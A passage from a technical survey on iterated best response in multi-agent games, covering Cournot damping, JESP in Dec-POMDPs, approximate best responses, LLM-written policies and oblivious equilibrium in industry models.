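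Histories grow with time, so it helps if the other agents' policies need less memory. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) represents each policy as a *finite-state controller*, a set of memory nodes that each have an action attached. The agent's observation determines which node comes next. The hidden state then includes the other agents' current nodes instead of their histories. Another agent with five nodes multiplies the number of hidden states by at most five, however long the game lasts.

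However, another agent's node does not record what that agent has just observed. If the agents' observations are correlated, the probability of agent $i$'s observation can depend on the other agents' previous nodes, which a POMDP does not allow. Work by You, Thomas and colleagues solves this by adding agent $i$'s latest observation to the hidden state.

The formulas also assume we know all the probabilities. If we have only a simulator of the game, we can combine it with the other agents' controllers to simulate the single-agent problem, as *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs* (2023) shows.

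### An example with competing firms

Even with exact best responses, the loop can fail. Cournot's model of competition shows this with simple arithmetic. $N$ firms make the same product at no cost, and each chooses how much to produce. The price is 12 minus the total output. If firm $i$ produces $q_i$ and the others produce $Q_{-i}$ in total, its profit is $q_i(12 - q_i - Q_{-i})$. This is highest at

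$$BR_i = \frac{12 - Q_{-i}}{2}$$

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. In equilibrium, all firms produce the same amount $q$, so $q = (12 - (N-1)q)/2$, which gives $q = 12/(N+1)$. That is 4 for two firms and 2.4 for four.

Suppose that every firm starts at 2 and that all firms update at the same time:

| Round | Output per firm, two firms | Output per firm, four firms | Four firms, moving 40% of the way |
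|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.875 | 0.375 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 5.44 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.97 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 4.02 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3.99 | 0 | 2.4 |

With two firms, each firm's output converges to 4. With four, outputs swing more and more widely until they alternate between 0 and 6 forever. This happens because when output is low, all four firms expand at once and together produce too much, so in the next round they all cut back too far.

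Whether this happens depends on the number of firms, $N$. Suppose each firm's output is $e$ above the equilibrium. The others' total is then $(N-1)e$ too high, so each firm's best response is $(N-1)e/2$ below the equilibrium. Each round therefore multiplies the error by $-(N-1)/2$. With two firms, this factor is −0.5 and the error shrinks. With three, it is −1, so firms that start at 2 alternate between 2 and 4. With four, it is −1.5, and the error grows until output hits zero.

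The remedy is *damping*, which means moving only a fraction α of the way to the best response:

$$q_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\, q + \alpha\, BR(q)$$

The error is now multiplied by

$$(1 - \alpha) - \alpha\,\frac{N-1}{2} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{N+1}{2}$$

It shrinks if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, so simultaneous updates converge when

$$0 < \alpha < \frac{4}{N+1}$$

The step has to be below 0.8 with four firms and below about 0.19 with 20. A step of $2/(N+1)$ makes the factor zero. For four firms that step is 0.4, and 40% of the way from 2 to 3 is 2.4.

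The firms reach equilibrium in one step only if they start with equal outputs. If their starting outputs differ, a 40% step still brings the total to its equilibrium value at once (as long as no best response is zero), but each firm's difference from the average shrinks by only a fifth per round.

Firms can also take turns. Starting from 2 each, the four firms move to 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125 in the first pass, and to about 2.56, 2.53, 2.39 and 2.26 in the second. Their outputs converge to 2.4 without damping because each firm responds to the changes earlier firms have already made. Taking turns works for any number of firms because Cournot's game is a potential game.

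Damping makes it harder to tell when to stop. With a step of 0.01, the four firms move only from 2 to 2.01 in the first round, so they may appear to have settled. But each could raise its profit from 8 to 9 by producing 3. The stopping rule should therefore check deviation gains rather than how far the policies moved.

We cannot average actions such as "go left" and "go right" as we can outputs, so for such choices a partial step means following the old policy with probability $1 - \alpha$ and the new one with probability $\alpha$. Mixing policies this way is not quite the same as averaging outputs. If each of the four firms produces 2 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, its average output is 2.4, but it could still gain 0.24 by always producing 2.4.

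Xu and colleagues soften the best response itself. Each agent has a default policy $q(a)$ and chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $q(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$, where $U(a)$ is the payoff from $a$ and β measures how well the agent optimises. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the default is an even mix, the agent picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. Unlike damping, this changes where the loop settles, because the agents never fully best respond. In their simulations of six drones, five had a β of 0.05. When the sixth had a β of 0.01, it climbed out of the others' way. When it had a β of 0.13, it flew almost straight and the others moved aside.

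### Who updates, and from where

The order of updating also matters when agents want the same thing. Take the two teammates who share a score of 0 if both choose 0, 100 if both choose 1, and −10 if they differ. Suppose they start with different choices. If they update at the same time, each switches to the other's previous choice, so they keep swapping forever and scoring −10. If they take turns, the first to move adopts the other's choice, and they match from then on. They get 100 if the agent choosing 0 moves first, and 0 if the agent choosing 1 does. Updating one randomly drawn agent at a time gives each result half the time.

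Simultaneous updates do have one advantage, which is that separate computers can work out all the best responses in parallel.

If the agents are interchangeable, they can all share one policy, so each round needs only one best response instead of $n$. However, replacing the shared policy changes every agent's policy at once, so four firms with a shared policy behave exactly as in the four-firm column of the table and need damping.

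A shared policy also rules out equilibria in which the agents play different roles. If two radio nodes with messages to send share a deterministic policy and have observed the same things, they either both transmit and collide or both stay silent. With separate policies, one can transmit while the other waits.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives an example in which the starting point determines the result. Two teammates each choose *a* or *b*. The team gets 2 if both choose *a*, 6 if both choose *b*, and −10 if they differ. Suppose both start by choosing *a* 90% of the time. The first agent expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 from *a* and −0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = −8.4 from *b*, so it settles on *a*. The second agent does the same, and the team gets 2. If both start by choosing *a* only 10% of the time,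 both settle on *b* and the team gets 6.

The threshold is 4/7, or about 57%. Only the second agent's starting policy matters, because the first agent replaces its own before any agent responds to it.

### Teams

In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2003) applied the loop to teams with a shared reward and called it *Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies* (JESP). JESP starts from random policies and updates the agents in turn, giving each the policy that maximises the team's expected reward while the others stay fixed. With $n$ agents, it stops once $n - 1$ agents in a row have failed to improve. This is enough because the last agent to update is already best responding. The version by You, Thomas and colleagues waits for $n$ failures, which also covers the case where no agent has updated yet.

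The shared reward never falls in JESP. An agent can always keep its old policy, so its best response scores at least as well for it and therefore for the whole team. If the loop accepts only strict improvements, it can never return to an earlier set of policies. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the loop must then stop, and it stops at a Nash equilibrium. This argument depends on both the shared reward and updating one agent at a time. Competing agents can undo each other's gains, and simultaneous updates can keep teammates swapping choices, as in the earlier example.

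In the worst case, JESP visits every joint policy and is no faster than exhaustive search, but it usually stops early in practice. When You et al. ran it from random starts on three standard problems, it needed an average of 21 updates on one and about three on each of the others.

Nair and colleagues tested JESP on a problem in which two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with riches. Each agent can open a door or listen, and listening reveals the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. Opening any door puts the tiger behind a random door again. The team loses 2 points if both agents listen. If both open the same door, the team gains 20 for the riches or loses 50 for the tiger. If they open different doors, it loses 100. If one opens a door while the other listens, the team gains 9 for the riches or loses 101 for the tiger.

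Over three steps, each agent has 2,187 policies, so there are 4.8 million pairs, but finding one agent's best response requires checking only 2,187 policies. Even so, a version of JESP that checked policies one by one took over five minutes. A version that solved the induced POMDP by dynamic programming took too little time to measure, and it handled seven steps in 30 seconds.

JESP may stop at a *local optimum*, where no agent can improve the result alone but several could if they changed together. Nair and colleagues saw this when they removed the penalty for jointly opening the right-hand door to the tiger. Both agents opening that door at every step then earns an average of 10 per step, or 20 over two steps. If both agents instead start by always listening, they earn a total of −4. An agent who opens a door alone on the first step expects −46. Even after hearing the tiger once, an agent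 who opens a door alone expects 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5, which is worse than −2 for listening again. So neither agent changes, and the team stays 24 points below what it could get.

The same thing can happen to the rescuers when the penalty for splitting up is 20 points. They would score higher by agreeing on a door than by following their signals, but the score falls if only one of them stops following the signal.

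The usual remedy is to restart the loop from many random policies and keep the best result. In tests by You, Thomas and colleagues on an endless version of the tiger problem with discounted rewards, one random start gave an average of −35.47. The best of 100 starts averaged 13.44, almost the same as a near-optimal solver's 13.448, but running all 100 took nearly three and a half hours.

They also tried taking each agent's starting policy from the solution to an easier problem, in which the agents can see each other's observations. This reached 13.44 in about 200 seconds. But on a problem with two recycling robots, it reached only about 26, compared with an average of 30.6 for a single random start.

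The loop can greatly improve even sensible starting policies. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) studies two travellers on a network of 25 junctions. Any of 14 roads may be blocked, and a traveller finds out only on reaching one end of the road. The problem has over 10 million states. Each traveller's starting policy is a best response to an imaginary partner who can see every blockage. The loop raised the average score from 517 to 873 in 28 minutes. An earlier version of JESP that relies on random simulation reached 531 in 69 minutes. The newer method is fast partly because nothing in this problem is random after the start, so it does not carry over to problems with noisy observations or uncertain movements.

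### Using risk to escape a local optimum

Sinha and colleagues change what the agents maximise. Instead of the expected total reward $X$, they use

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X}\right]$$

with λ above zero. The exponential gives high rewards extra weight, so the agents become risk-seeking. As λ shrinks to zero, the formula turns back into the ordinary expected reward.

In the game with payoffs of 2, 6 and −10, suppose again that both agents start with *a* 90% of the time. At λ = 1, *a* is worth about 1.9 to the first agent and *b* about 3.7, because a 10% chance of 6 now outweighs a 90% chance of −10. The first agent switches to *b*, then the second does too, and the team gets a payoff of 6.

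Optimism helps here because the second agent can respond and make the high reward certain. If the reward depended on luck, a risk-seeking team would be gambling. The algorithm therefore gradually lowers λ to zero and finishes by maximizing ordinary expected rewards.

It combines this with damping, called *conservative policy iteration* in this setting. If agents take full steps, their policies become deterministic after the first round. Some situations then never come up, so how the agents would act in them doesn't affect the score, and the loop cannot improve their behaviour there. With partial steps, more situations continue to come up.

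The agents also have limited memory. In most of the experiments, each has only two memory states, and its policy specifies what to store as well as what to do. The algorithm updates the policy one time step at a time, from the last to the first. This takes time and computer memory polynomial in the size of the model, including the memory states. The algorithm finds only a local optimum, so this is consistent with the NEXP-hardness result.

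Sinha and colleagues prove that, for a fixed λ, no full or partial update lowers the risk-adjusted score. They also prove that the policies approach a limit where no agent can improve its behaviour at any single time step. With full steps, the loop reaches this limit in finitely many rounds. These guarantees do not cover the phase when λ is falling, and the ordinary expected reward may drop during that phase.

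When agents have limited memory, the loop can converge to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose an agent does not store a useful clue at step 1 and ignores its memory at step 2. It gains nothing by storing the clue if it will ignore it later, or by checking its memory if no clue was stored. The loop can therefore stop here, even though the agent would gain by changing both choices together.

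In the tiger problem with 100 steps, versions without partial steps scored −200, with or without risk-seeking, which is what the agents get by listening at every step. The version with only partial steps scored 92, and the full method scored 120. In a problem where two robots push boxes for 100 steps, the full method scored 2,352, while versions missing partial steps, risk-seeking or both scored at most 772. However, all versions used the same settings, which Sinha and colleagues had tuned for the full method.

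Algorithms that use longer histories still do better on the tiger problem, scoring about 171. The gap narrows as the new method gets more memory, and with four memory states it scores 152. In a problem with two Mars rovers and 100 steps, the new method scores 253, compared with 250 and 234 for the two competing algorithms. These scores are the best of five random starts, so this method also relies on restarts.

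### Stopping early as a model of people

Some researchers deliberately stop the loop after a few rounds. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, and a player at each higher level best responds to the level below. If the starting policies are the level-0 rule, $k$ rounds of simultaneous, undamped updates produce the level-$k$ policies. Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (2011), in *Using Iterated Reasoning to Predict Opponent Strategies*, report that behavioural economists use this model because people in experiments reason strategically, but only up to a point.

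With four firms and a level-0 output of 2, firms at levels 1 to 4 produce 3, 1.5, 3.75 and 0.375. Each extra level of reasoning moves a firm's output further from the equilibrium, because the firm assumes that all its competitors reason exactly one level below it.

In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, each level instead best responds to a mix of all lower levels. If we weight the lower levels equally, levels 1 to 4 produce 3, 2.25, 2.375 and about 2.39, approaching the equilibrium of 2.4. In applications, the weights come from data on how people play.

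Both models depend on the choice of level 0, which is hard to justify when there are several simple rules. Wunder and colleagues therefore use a range of level-0 players. In their game, three lemonade vendors each choose one of 12 beaches around an island every day for 100 days. Each vendor earns the sum of the distances to the nearest competitor on each side, so the three always share 24 points. Two vendors on opposite sides of the island together get 18 points, wherever the third one goes.

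A level-0 vendor stays put with some probability and otherwise moves to a random beach. A level-1 vendor does not know its competitors' probabilities of staying put, so it faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes them. It estimates them from the other vendors' past moves, and its best response is to favour the beach opposite whichever competitor is more likely to stay put.

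## How is a best response found when that problem is itself too large?

Fixing the other agents' policies leaves a single-agent problem, but that problem may still have trillions of states or histories. In that case, the solver can only approximate a best response. Suppose its policy always earns at most $\varepsilon_2$ less than a true best response, and the loop stops once no agent's new policy earns over $\varepsilon_1$ more than its old one. The two shortfalls add up, so the old policies form an $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)$-equilibrium. If $\varepsilon_2$ is unknown, the loop may have stopped only because the solver was too weak to find a better policy.

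### Approximating the value of each state

The *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on if it acts optimally. An agent that knows every state's value can find its best response by comparing actions one step ahead.

One way to compute values is *linear programming*, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Consider a firm whose competitors' policies are fixed. It earns 1 per period while small and 3 while large. A small firm can pay 1 to become large from the next period on, and a large firm stays large. Each period's profit counts 0.9 times as much as the previous period's. A state must be worth at least as much as any single action in it would bring:

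- $V(\text{large}) \ge 3 + 0.9\,V(\text{large})$
- $V(\text{small}) \ge 1 + 0.9\,V(\text{small})$, for staying small
- $V(\text{small}) \ge 0 + 0.9\,V(\text{large})$, for growing

The smallest numbers that satisfy all three are 30 for large and 27 for small, and these are the true values. In general, the program is

$$\min_V \sum_s c(s)\,V(s) \quad \text{such that} \quad V(s) \ge R(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

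for every state $s$ and action $a$, where β is the discount factor and the weights $c(s)$ are any positive numbers. This has one unknown per state and one constraint per state and action, which is far too many for an industry with quadrillions of states.

Farias and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by writing the value as a weighted sum of *features*, so that the program only has to find the weights. Their main version has one term for each level a firm can be at, and each term depends on the firm's own level and the number of firms at that term's level. With 20 firms and 40 levels, that takes 40 × 40 × 21 = 33,600 weights.

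Poor features can lead to a bad strategy even when the approximate values are close to the true ones. Suppose the features force the small and the large firm to have the same value. The smallest number that satisfies every constraint is 30, which is correct for the large firm and 11% too high for the small one. But a small firm that relies on these values sees no benefit in growing, so it stays small and earns 10 instead of 27.

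To reduce the number of constraints, Farias and colleagues keep only those for a sample of states. The sample has to include the states that matter. If we drop the large firm's constraint in the example, the common value falls from 30 to 10. They therefore take the sample from a simulation of the industry, and repeat these steps:

1. Simulate 6,000 periods with every firm using the current strategy, discard the first 1,000, and count how often each state occurs.
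2. Solve the linear program with constraints only for the states that occurred, using their frequencies as the weights $c(s)$.
3. Estimate by simulation how much one firm would gain by switching to the resulting strategy. Stop if the average gain is below 0.005.
4. Otherwise, move the feature weights part of the way towards the new solution. The fraction in round $i$ is $i^{-2/3}$, so it is a quarter in round 8 and a ninth in round 27.

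Step 4 is a form of damping, which is useful here because all firms share one strategy.

The firms' decisions about selling the business make the program nonlinear. Farias and colleagues get around this by fixing the rule for when to sell, solving for investment, updating the rule and repeating. They also limit investment to a finite number of levels, usually 50.

### How well did it work?

The right features depend on the industry. A firm's own level and the sum of all firms' levels explain 97% of the variation in its value in a model where firms compete on quality, but only 60% in a model where they compete on capacity. In the capacity model, no firm ever uses more capacity than it has at level 4, so two competitors at level 4 are much tougher than one at level 8, although the sum is the same. The version with one term per level worked reasonably well in both models.

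A small number of constraints may be enough. In a capacity model with four firms and 2,860 states, keeping only the 250 most visited states changed the estimated values by 1.2% on average. With 100 states, the change was 11.5%.

For industries with three to five firms, Farias and colleagues could compute the exact equilibrium and compare their approximation with it. Long-run averages such as investment, consumer surplus, market shares and the rate of entry were all within 9% of the exact figures, and many were within 2%. The approximation took minutes, while the exact solution took several hours for five firms. For 20 and 40 firms, they compared the approximation with oblivious equilibrium, in which each firm responds to a long-run average of the industry. They chose settings where oblivious equilibrium is known to be accurate. The differences were at most 8.2%, and the runs took hours.

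These results are encouraging, but similar averages do not imply that the gains from deviating are small. For the capacity model, Farias and colleagues also tuned one parameter of the linear program on the small industries, so those tests are not fully independent.

They also prove a guarantee. Suppose the program includes all constraints. The policy it produces then falls short of a true best response by at most

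$$M \cdot \frac{2}{(1-\beta)^2} \cdot \min_{\text{weights}} \max_s \left| V^*(s) - \hat V(s) \right|$$

on average over starting states. Here $V^*$ is the true value and $\hat V$ the weighted sum of features. $M$ is large if the new policy often visits states that had little weight in the program. It follows that if the loop converges, and the features can closely match the true values, the result is close to an equilibrium.

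The bound is too loose to certify a particular result. The tests use β = 0.925, for which the middle factor is about 356. If $M$ is 1 and the best features are off by 1 in some state, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 356, even though a firm in the three-firm quality model is worth less than 200. The theorem also assumes convergence. It averages the gains over states, so a firm could still gain a lot in a rare state.

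Some industries fall between the two sets of tests, including the common case of tens of firms in which a few large ones hold much of the market. These industries are too big to solve exactly, and oblivious equilibrium may be inaccurate because a single large firm can move the average. Farias and colleagues report that their loop converges for these industries too, and they expect the same features to work, but they had no benchmark to check this against.

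### Leaving out most of the world

An agent may interact with only a small part of a large system. *Influence-based abstraction* models just that part and predicts how the rest affects it. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) gives the example of a rover driving towards a site on another planet. A satellite sometimes sends the rover a route plan, which makes its next step more likely to succeed. Whether the satellite sends one depends on its battery and possibly on much else, such as the needs of other rovers, but the rover only needs to predict whether the next plan will arrive.

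The small model therefore contains the rover's position, whether it has a plan, and the history of when plans were available, which carries some information about the battery. Let $x$ be the local state, $d$ the relevant local history and $y$ the outside event that matters, here the satellite's action. The probability of the next local state is

$$\bar T(x' \mid x, d, a) = \sum_y T(x' \mid x, y, a)\, I(y \mid d)$$

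where $I(y \mid d)$, the *influence*, is the probability of the event given the history. If $I$ is exact, a best response in the small model is also a best response in the full one.

Computing $I$ exactly is usually infeasible, because the number of histories doubles with every step at which a plan may or may not be available. Congeduti and colleagues instead simulate the full system a limited number of times and train a neural network to predict $y$ from $d$. Any solver can then work on the small model, which takes much less computation to simulate than the full system. Within iterated best response, one would have to retrain the network whenever the other agents' policies change, since the influence depends on those policies.

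Let $h$ be the number of steps, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward in absolute size, and $e$ the network's largest error for any history, measured as the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities. Congeduti and colleagues prove that the resulting policy loses at most

$$2h^2 R_{\max}\, e$$

compared with a true best response. If each agent's policy is optimal in its own small model, the policies therefore form an ε-equilibrium with ε equal to this bound.

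Suppose a plan arrives with probability 0.50 and the network predicts 0.51. The predicted probability that no plan arrives is also off by 0.01, so $e$ is 0.02. If each reward is at most 1 in absolute value, then over 10 steps the loss is at most 4, while the total rewards of two policies can differ by up to 20. Over 100 steps the bound rises to 400, but the total rewards can differ by only 200. The bound is informative only if $e$ is below $1/h$.

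It also depends on the worst error for any history, including very rare ones, while training reduces the average error. In practice, the average error seems to be a good guide to the quality of the policy. Congeduti and colleagues tested the rover, a traffic light at one of four crossings, and one of two firefighters protecting three houses. In all three, the policies improved as the network's average error fell, and the rover's policy was close to optimal after six passes through the training data. The bounds apply only when the agent can observe its entire local state.

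### How much memory does a best responder need?

Another way to shrink the problem is to ignore old history. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors opponent always shows the move that would have beaten your previous one, you can win every throw after the first by remembering only your own last move. If you just showed rock, your opponent will show paper next, so scissors will win.

Zhu and Lin (2025) prove a general version of this in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*. A *K-memory strategy* depends only on the current state and on the states and actions of the last $K$ steps. If all other agents use such strategies, the remaining agent has a deterministic best response that looks back no further than the longest memory among them. The current state and those last few steps determine the probabilities of what happens next, so they can serve as the state of an ordinary MDP.

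If every agent starts with at most $K$ steps of memory, iterated best response therefore never needs longer memories. Zhu and Lin also prove that for every $K$ there is an equilibrium in which all agents use $K$-memory strategies, which may have to randomise, but they do not show that iterated best response finds it. Even short memories can require a lot of computation, since five throws of rock-paper-scissors have 9⁵ = 59,049 possible histories.

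The result fails if an opponent randomly picks one of several strategies at the start and keeps it for the whole match. Suppose you play matching pennies and win if the coins match. Your opponent's coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with equal probability, and you don't know which. Copying the last toss wins you an average of 0.04 per round, and following the majority of the last five wins 0.073. If you follow the majority of all tosses so far, your average approaches 0.2, the most you could earn even if you knew the coin's bias. Older tosses never stop being useful, so no fixed amount of memory is enough.

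Zhu and Lin show that responding to such a mixture amounts to solving a POMDP whose hidden state includes the opponent's strategy. Replacing the mixture with a single strategy that draws from it again at every step might avoid this, but in the example that strategy would be a fair coin, against which nobody can earn more than 0. Zhu and Lin call the replacement equivalent to the mixture for memoryless strategies in repeated games, but their calculation assumes that the responder also ignores the past.

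This also matters for damping when an agent draws at random between its old and new policies. The other agents may need more memory if it draws once per match, because they then face a mixture, but not if it draws again at each step.

All of these results assume that everyone can see the state and all actions. Otherwise, a best response may need to remember a long history even when the opponents are memoryless. For example, a rescuer who hears several signals before choosing a door should take all of them into account.

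### Sampling beliefs

When an agent cannot see the state, its belief may cover too many states to list. A *particle filter* represents the belief by a sample of possible states, or particles, each with a weight. After every action, it moves each particle to a randomly drawn next state and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the agent's observation given that state. In the rescue problem, we could start with 50 particles for "left" and 50 for "right", each with weight 1. A left signal multiplies the "left" weights by 0.8 and the "right" weights by 0.2, so "left" has 40 of the remaining 50 units of weight, or 80%.

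*Sparse sampling* uses such beliefs to plan. It builds a tree of possible actions and a limited number of sampled observations, then works backwards from the end. The amount of computation depends on the number of particles and the depth of the tree, not directly on the number of states, so the method also works for continuous positions. In iterated best response, each particle would contain a state and the other agents' histories, and those agents' actions would come from their fixed policies.

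*Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* extends the idea to games in which no policy is fixed yet. An agent's belief given only its own history is then undefined, because it depends on the others' policies. The method instead computes a belief for each *joint* history, which lists what all agents have done and observed, and requires each agent to act the same way wherever its own history is the same. It replaces the whole best-response loop, not just the inner step, by solving for both players of a zero-sum game at once with an algorithm that repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have done better.

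Errors in the estimated payoffs carry over to NashConv, and the paper proves that enough particles keep these errors small with high probability. It describes the bounds as extremely loose. By its formula, a five-step game without discounting requires hundreds of thousands of particles per belief to guarantee an error below the largest possible payoff, even for a single pair of policies.

Their own test used 100. A pursuer and an evader move on a continuous plane, and each can see only which quadrant the other is in. Solving five steps of this game 100 times took about 20 minutes on a laptop. To estimate exploitability, they ran a single-agent planner against the computed policies. The estimate is too low whenever the planner misses the best reply.

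*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses particles, but has every player take small steps in the direction that improves its own result instead of computing best responses. These steps may not lead to an equilibrium, but Krusniak and colleagues found that the method converged reliably enough for planning robots' movements.

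### Learning the policy, or having a model write it

*Deep reinforcement learning* needs only a simulator. A neural network chooses the actions and plays many games against the fixed policies, while a training algorithm makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Some networks can learn what to remember, so nobody has to choose features or a memory length. But there is normally no bound on how far the trained policy falls short of a best response, and if training stalls, the fixed policies may look unbeatable when they are not. A method that takes less computation, used for the board game Diplomacy, is to sample some candidate moves and pick the best.

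Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, have a large language model write the policy as a computer program. Their method builds on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which respond to a mix of earlier policies instead of only the latest one:

1. Play all existing programs against each other and compute an equilibrium mix of them.
2. Give the language model the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the mix or a description of how they play. Ask it for a program that does well against them.
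3. Run the new program against the mix and measure its average score.
4. If it loses, show the model the program and its score and ask for a better one, up to ten times.
5. Add the program to the set and start again, for 20 rounds in total.

One variant skips step 4. Another replaces it with AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search that keeps many programs and has the model modify the most successful ones. All three use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025.

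Hennes and colleagues tested the method on 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions, and on 100-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. The three poker opponents were an equilibrium strategy for a single hand, a player who always calls, and one who folds whenever possible.

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average score | Worst loss | Poker: average score | Worst loss |
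|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, one attempt | 130 | 67 | 40 | 20 |
| Model, up to ten further attempts | 160 | 38 | 44 | 10 |
| Model with evolutionary search | 51 | 25 | 49 | 4 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 | 13 | 58 |
| Equilibrium of a single hand | – | – | 40 | 0 |

The worst loss is the average result against whichever opponent did best. Hennes and colleagues use it as an approximate measure of exploitability, but it is only a lower bound, because a true best responder could win more. A loss of 423 therefore shows that the policy from deep reinforcement learning is far from an equilibrium, but a loss of 4 in poker does not show that the evolved programs are close to one, since none of the three opponents adapts to them. In rock-paper-scissors, the worst losses of 25 and 38 varied so much between runs that the difference between them may be due to chance.

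The language model seems to have used the information about its opponents, rather than only repeating rock-paper-scissors tactics that were probably in its training data. When Hennes and colleagues left out all of that information in one test, the average score was still 135, but the worst loss rose to 614.

Programs have the advantage of being readable by people. The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds and uses this to calculate the expected gain from a raise. Against the player who folds whenever possible, it soon learns to bluff with any hand. A reply to a mixture of opponents has to adapt in this way, since the program must work out during the match which of them it is facing. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle games such as Stratego, where a description of the situation and the opponents may be too long for the model's input.

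## When can the other agents be replaced by an average?

In a large population, random differences between individuals' choices mostly cancel out. If 10,000 drivers each take a certain road with probability 0.6, the share on that road will almost always be between 58.5% and 61.5%. A driver can therefore plan for 60% without knowing anything about particular drivers. More generally, each agent can respond to the *mean field*, which is the distribution of the other agents over states or actions. Each agent then needs to consider only its own state and a forecast of this distribution, so its problem does not grow with the number of agents.

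The other agents can be replaced by an average only if all the agents are interchangeable, meaning that they face the same rules and affect each other only through how many of them are in each state or choose each action. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) describes how to relax this requirement by giving each group, such as cars and lorries, its own distribution.

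### Oblivious equilibrium

Economists used this idea to avoid tracking the quadrillions of industry states in the model of competing firms. *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics With Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008) introduced *oblivious equilibrium*, in which each firm bases its decisions only on its own level and the long-run average number of firms at each level, rather than on its competitors' current levels.

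Let $\tilde s_\pi$ be the average industry when every firm follows strategy π. Suppose that one firm at level $x$ follows π′ instead and assumes that the industry always stays at this average. It then expects

$$\tilde V(x \mid \pi', \pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \beta^k \big(\text{profit}(x_k, \tilde s_\pi) - \text{investment}_k\big)\right]$$

where β is the discount factor and $x_k$ is the firm's level after $k$ periods. The strategy π is an oblivious equilibrium if no π′ does better at any level. If firms can come and go, the sum also includes the money a firm gets for selling the business, and new firms enter until the expected value of entering equals the setup cost.

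In 2010, Weintraub and colleagues published an algorithm that searches for the right entry rate and runs a damped best-response loop for each rate it tries:

1. Pick the entry rate halfway between a lower and an upper limit.
2. Work out the average industry that the current strategy produces, compute one firm's best response to it, and move the strategy part of the way there. Repeat until the strategy stops changing.
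3. If entering is worth more than it costs, raise the lower limit to the current rate. Otherwise, reduce the upper limit to it. Return to step 1 until the value and the cost are nearly equal.

Computing each best response means solving a problem for a single firm. In the paper's experiments, this problem never had more than 100 states, and the algorithm always finished in under 30 seconds. The paper reports that the algorithm typically takes less than a minute even with thousands of firms, but gives no proof that it always terminates.

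### How much could a firm gain by paying attention?

A firm that tracked its competitors could do better than an oblivious one. Weintraub and colleagues prove that its gain, averaged over the industry states that occur in the long run, is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_y \left|\text{profit}(y, s) - \text{profit}(y, \tilde s)\right|\right]$$

where $s$ is the actual industry state. The deviating firm can exploit only the gap between actual profits and the profits it would earn in an average industry. Adding up discounted gaps gives the factor $1/(1-\beta)$. The 2 is there because the gap matters once for the new strategy and once for the old one. With their β of 0.95, the whole factor is 40.

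One can estimate this bound by simulation without knowing the exact equilibrium or the deviating firm's best response. Like Farias and colleagues' guarantee, however, it can be small even when a firm could gain a lot by deviating in rare states.

The table gives results from a sharper version of the bound, as percentages of a firm's value. Moving from level 10 to level 20 raises a firm's profit by 7% when consumers care little about quality and by 40% when they care a lot.

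| Entry and exit | Consumers care little about quality | Consumers care a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Random number of entrants | 3% with 150 firms, 2% with 250 | 4% with 200 firms, 2% with 700 |
| Nearly constant number of entrants | 3% with 60 firms, 2% with 125 | 3% with 125 firms, 2% with 350 |
| No entry or exit | under 0.5% with 5 firms | 2% with 20 firms, 1% with 100 |

The less the number of firms fluctuates, the fewer firms the approximation needs.

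The bound can be much higher than the actual gain from deviating. For industries with four firms, Weintraub and colleagues could compute the exact equilibrium and the actual gain, and the bound was often 10 to 20 times too high. In one case the bound was 31% and the actual gain was at most 1.8%. Average investment, market shares and consumer surplus in that case were all within about 2% of their values in the exact equilibrium.

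But a small gain from deviating does not guarantee accurate predictions. In another four-firm industry, where investment was expensive, a firm could gain only 0.3%, yet average investment was 21% lower than in the exact equilibrium.

### One dominant firm

Fluctuations do not cancel out if one firm is very large. Suppose each firm's sales vary independently by about 10% a year. With 100 equal firms, total sales vary by about 1%. If one firm has half the market, total sales vary by at least 5%, however many small firms share the other half. A competitor that tracks the large firm has a real advantage over one that assumes an average year.

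Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, in *Oblivious Equilibrium*, state a *light-tail condition* that rules this out. Let $g(x)$ be the largest relative change in any firm's profit per unit of change in the share of firms at level $x$. For every ε above zero, there must be a level $z$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g(\tilde x)\, \mathbf{1}\{\tilde x > z\}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

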